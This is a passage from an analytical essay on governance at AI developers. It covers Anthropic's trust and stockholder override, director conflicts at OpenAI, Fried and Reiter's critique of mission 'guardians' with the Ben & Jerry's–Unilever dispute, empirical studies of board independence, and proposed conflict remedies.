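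The size of the holding matters. If a delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, a director with $3 million in stock would lose $150,000, which a billionaire would barely notice but a professor might. At the price on 20 November, the same 5% drop would cost a co-founder with 240 million shares about $1.1 billion. If the co-founder kept the pledge to give away 80%, the personal loss would be about $210 million, and the intended recipients would bear the rest.

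Delaware law would not require any of these directors to recuse themselves over their shares, but the trustees could be stricter and elect only people who agreed to take their pay in cash and hold no Anthropic stock. This would narrow the field of candidates, since some experienced executives and technologists already own shares, but it would bring the directors closer to the trustees' own standard of having no financial stake.

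Directors can also have conflicts through their other jobs. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic sells to drug companies and has opened its own life sciences laboratory. The prospectus features Lilly, a Novartis rival, as a customer. Narasimhan would have good reason to leave the room if the board discussed Lilly's plans. None of this would normally prevent him from judging whether a model was safe, but he might need to recuse himself if the model had been built mainly for drug research.

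### Whether stockholders could override the trust

The arrangement always allowed stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the 2023 terms, this required a supermajority, the size of which would grow over time. The trustees could also amend the arrangement jointly with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

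A supermajority of investors can remove the trust's powers, so they could do it when the trust is about to cost them money, which is when it should matter most. Anthropic called the provision a "failsafe", arguing that nobody had tried such a trust before and that it's rare to get something like this right the first time. This argument is reasonable, since trustees who chose terrible directors could otherwise do lasting damage, but how persuasive it is depends on who can assemble the supermajority.

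Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years, so outsiders could not check its terms. In early October 2026, loops studied the company's charter and found no way for stockholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. He inferred that any override had to be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement on 26 October, as exhibits to its prospectus.

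Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees, who build and sell the models, can together overrule the trust. If so, the old criticism needs to change. Amazon and Google could not vote the trust away because they hold non-voting stock, and public stockholders could not outvote the founders.

That is probably the more important risk in a dispute over a release. The founders and many employees would have worked on the model for months, and most of them would gain if it sold well. At OpenAI in November 2023, employees helped reverse the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote instead. They lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so anyone who had already left for a rival could not vote.

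Neither the trustees nor the founders can act alone. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trustees against the founders. The founders might also disagree among themselves, and at least four of the seven must agree to control the vote of their special share.

Mowshowitz also expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". This is likely while they and the trust's directors get along, but the trust's four directors are a board majority and could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if his sister and the other two directors voted against it. The founders' 50.1% would not let them replace those four.

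## Whether directors without a stake govern better

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors may not own shares in the company, and in 2019 OpenAI limited how many of its directors could have a stake. Both rules assume that people with no money at risk will serve the mission better. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that such people can harm investors and their own mission at the same time.

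### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter write about "guardians", people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a public mission and who choose their own successors. Ordinary directors have reason to protect investors' money because investors can dismiss them and often pay them partly in shares. Guardians lack both incentives. A company can't offer them a bonus for serving the mission, because nobody can measure how much an AI developer has benefited humanity.

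Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because they need investors' money and the goodwill of founders and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians may also do too much, sacrificing profits to their personal reading of the mission and achieving the opposite of what they wanted.

They add that rivals will take up whatever a cautious company abandons. Suppose OpenAI's directors delay a model for three months and a competitor releases an equally capable one after two weeks. OpenAI's investors lose three months of sales, but the delay keeps such a model from the public for only two weeks. This is a good argument about dangers that any similar model would create, but it is weaker for faults in OpenAI's own models and tests. The Hugging Face break-in came from an OpenAI test, and stopping that test would have helped regardless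 of what competitors were doing.

The evidence comes from three companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter know of no others where guardians' missions conflict so sharply with investors' interests. Fortune (2026) summarised that one of the three failed, one "already melted down once" and the third was about to go public. Three cases can show that such an arrangement can fail, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, but he does not say which side hired him.

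### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. They were its largest shareholders, so they personally lost part of any profit the company gave up for those causes. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company.

To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of 11. Unilever filled two seats. Nine independent directors held the rest and elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if most of the nine asked it to. The independent directors were responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled the money and operations and appointed the chief executive.

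For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold it in Israel. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", a promise the independent directors publicly disowned. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

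The independent directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million to human rights organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Fortune (2024). It then refused to fund her choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and censored their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied censoring them.

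Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt Unilever's investors and made permanent the sales they had wanted to end. The harm to investors is harder to establish than Fried and Reiter suggest. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just released disappointing results, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. Another report they cite links the chief executive's later departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott did bring lawsuits, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million in shares, but selling them to other investors did not cost Unilever that amount.

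The damage to the mission is clearer, though it does not quite prove that the independent directors had too much power. They could announce a boycott, but they could not stop Unilever from transferring the business to Zinger. Directors with full control of the company could have stopped it. The case may therefore show the danger of dividing power badly more than the danger of giving it to people without shares.

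### The fight over who may serve

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum set a nine-year limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted years already served, which forced out Mittal, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the board's eight members had left, and the other two had ties to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

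The other dispute was about the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the company. Mittal was one of its trustees and also ran the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that had received $104,000 from the Foundation. A watchdog group complained to the Internal Revenue Service about the payment, but no public finding of wrongdoing seems to have followed. Still, Mittal plainly had a conflict of interest, even though she owned no shares. She should have disclosed it and stayed out of the decision, but Fried and Reiter's account does not establish whether she did.

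Unilever demanded an audit in April 2025 and cut off the Foundation's money in June, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. In a court filing published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), Mittal's side replied that Unilever's litigation lawyers had arranged the audit during a lawsuit. Both complaints may be justified, since a grant to a trustee's own organisation deserves an audit but the trustee's opponent in court is a poor choice to run it.

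On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit. He ruled that the merger agreement did not let them sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the court has not yet decided whether the term limit was lawful.

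Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the Foundation. Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). In September Magnum accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation in March. No court has decided any of these allegations.

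### What carries over to an AI developer

OpenAI's mission is also vague, and it gives critics less to cite than Ben & Jerry's did. Ben & Jerry's had a list of 11 social priorities, such as sustainable farming, and its charter called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott went beyond both. OpenAI's mission has no such list, and almost any decision about AI could fit it.

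The effect of time also applies to AI labs. The first independent directors in 2000 had served quietly on the old board, and Unilever could not have predicted what their successors would do in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot know who will sit on their boards in 20 years either.

Power is distributed very differently at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever's successor could rewrite the eligibility rules for the independent Ben & Jerry's directors who were supposed to restrain it. OpenAI Group cannot change its governance guidelines without the approval of the Foundation, which appoints all of its directors. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep that power even if it sold its whole 26% stake. Two attorneys general can also go to court to protect OpenAI's mission. Ben & Jerry's was an ordinary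 for-profit company, and its independent directors have largely failed to establish a right to sue on its behalf.

But an AI developer's employees can do more damage by leaving than an ice-cream maker's can. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a second case of double trouble, because the directors endangered the company by dismissing Sam Altman, he returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left. They may be right that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, but nobody knows what Altman would have done if the directors had not dismissed him.

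Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite his own $4 billion stake, which is some evidence against the simpler view that a stake makes directors careful.

They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because stockholders can override the trust, a provision they call a "kill switch". But they wrote before the company's listing gave the co-founders and employees so many of the votes. The provision now seems to protect outside investors only when those insiders agree with them.

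The two authors also claim less about society's interests than about investors'. They say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors can't remove. An investor could reasonably avoid such a company even if everyone else was glad to have its guardians.

### What larger studies found

*The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, 2002) studied more than 900 of the largest US public companies and found that those with more independent boards did no better. Bhagat and Black measured independence by subtracting the percentage of inside directors on each board in 1991 from the percentage of independent ones. They compared this measure with the company's profitability, growth and share returns between 1985 and 1995. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat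 and Black found no evidence that this helped.

Cause and effect are hard to separate when companies choose their own boards. To get around this, Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (*When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, 2010) used rules from the early 2000s that forced many US companies to add outside directors. They estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, partly from how much financial analysts disagreed about its earnings. Adding outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get.

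That result is the more useful one for AI developers because outsiders find them very hard to understand. Selling a director's shares would not have helped OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learn anything about the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies controlled by foundations are closer to OpenAI's structure. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021) examined 113 such companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation's board was from its company's managers. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance works by making managers concentrate on profit. The finding therefore may not count against OpenAI's overlapping boards, since OpenAI's Foundation sometimes has to make managers put other goals ahead of profit.

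Fried and Reiter similarly argue that the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, mostly want what other shareholders want. The foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits to pay for research, and the trust needs Hershey's profits to pay for a school.

Control by a charity can be expensive for shareholders. In 2002 the Hershey trust announced that it might sell its controlling stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) measured changes in Hershey's share price relative to those expected from the wider market's movements. On that measure, the announcement raised the price by more than 25%, and the cancellation lowered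 it by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

All four studies measure financial results, which are a poor guide to whether directors served a mission. By these measures, OpenAI's board would do worse if it gave up $1 billion in sales to fix a dangerous model than if it ignored the danger and, by luck, no harm followed.

A company's survival is a poor measure of how well its board governs, since serving the mission may in an extreme case mean closing the company. The number of delayed releases is also a poor measure, because a board has fewer reasons to delay models that managers have tested properly. Outsiders would have to examine individual decisions, including what the directors knew, what they did and whether their reasons were good.

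### Replies to Fried and Reiter

Fried and Reiter's description of guardians as "answerable to nobody but themselves" overstates the freedom of OpenAI's directors, because the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in 2025, by Not For Private Gain's count, and can enforce them. Fried and Reiter reply that the officials may lack the will, the means or the political influence to do so. The Hershey case also suggests that an attorney general who does act may be thinking about local voters, even though OpenAI's mission concerns people everywhere.

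Court rulings offer less evidence. The MPower decision of July 2026 was the first to address how a public benefit corporation's balancing duty applies when control changes hands, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). The outcome supports Fried and Reiter's view that investors have little legal protection.

Fixed terms would help limit entrenchment. Mittal joined the Ben & Jerry's board in 2008 and stayed for 17 years. Magnum's term limit was a problem because the owner imposed it on directors while they were suing. A company could instead give nine directors nine-year terms that start a year apart, so that one seat would fall vacant each year and nobody could remove the whole board by changing a rule. Nine-year terms would also protect a dissenter better than the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees.

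Guardians could also publish their reasons. An explanation with examples might not have saved the OpenAI board's decision in November 2023, but it would have let people judge whether the directors were defending the mission or pursuing a quarrel. However, a board that publicly accuses a named person of dishonesty may face a defamation suit like Mittal's.

The most important objection to Fried and Reiter's proposal is that it would replace the guardians with directors who answer to investors, and who therefore have a reason to discount harm to everybody else. Fried and Reiter think stockholders would probably not use a kill switch "when humanity is actually at risk". That assumes the stockholders would recognise the risk in time and believe a warning that was about to cost them money. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with valuable shares took only a few days to decide that the board was wrong.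 A large stake in the company still seems a bigger danger than no stake when directors make decisions about dangerous models, although the Ben & Jerry's case is a fair warning that people without shares have their own interests in grants, public statements and purchases.

### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals for reducing directors' conflicts deal with only one part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would miss | Main cost |
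|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | A director's gain from a supplier, customer or rival | Jobs, friendships and favoured causes | Taxes, and fewer willing candidates |
| Blind trust | Knowledge of which listed shares one owns | Large private holdings | Fees, and some false reassurance |
| Paid full-time directors | Lack of time, and outside jobs | Dependence on the salary | Pay, and the loss of working executives |
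| Separate counsel | Reliance on the company's lawyers in a deal with the company | Facts that managers do not report | Fees and slower negotiations |
| Public recusal records | Outsiders' ignorance of who stepped aside | Conflicts that nobody notices | Some loss of confidentiality |

Divestment is the most complete remedy for a financial conflict. It is also the hardest to impose on someone like Altman, whose $1.7 billion stake is in Helion, a private company with few possible buyers. US officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, but company directors have no such right.

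A blind trust would do little about the conflict of interest from Altman's stake in Helion. The manager of such a trust buys and sells without telling the owner, who eventually no longer knows what is in it. This works for a portfolio of listed shares, but Altman would know that he still owned about a third of Helion until he read that the stake had been sold.

Full-time directors would be better informed. A 40-hour week would give OpenAI's outside directors about eight times as long for the job as they had in 2024. Paying all 11 Foundation directors $1 million a year would cost $11 million, about 1% of the Foundation's planned annual spending. But a director who needs the salary may hesitate to upset whoever decides on reappointment, so directors should serve a single long term. Bret Taylor and the other chief executives on the board would also have to choose between OpenAI and their own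 companies.

Separate counsel would have been most valuable during the 2025 restructuring. Such counsel would need to report to directors who serve only the Foundation, because lawyers who take instructions from the nine people on both boards would face the same divided loyalties as their clients.

A useful recusal record would include what a director did before recusing themselves. For Helion, it would list Altman's recommendation of the company as well as the vote he missed. OpenAI could publish such entries after a six-month delay to protect negotiations. It could start with this record and separate counsel, because neither requires anyone to leave the board or sell anything. It could then require the five members of the Safety and Security Committee to divest, beginning with Adam D'Angelo's reported shares in Cerebras.
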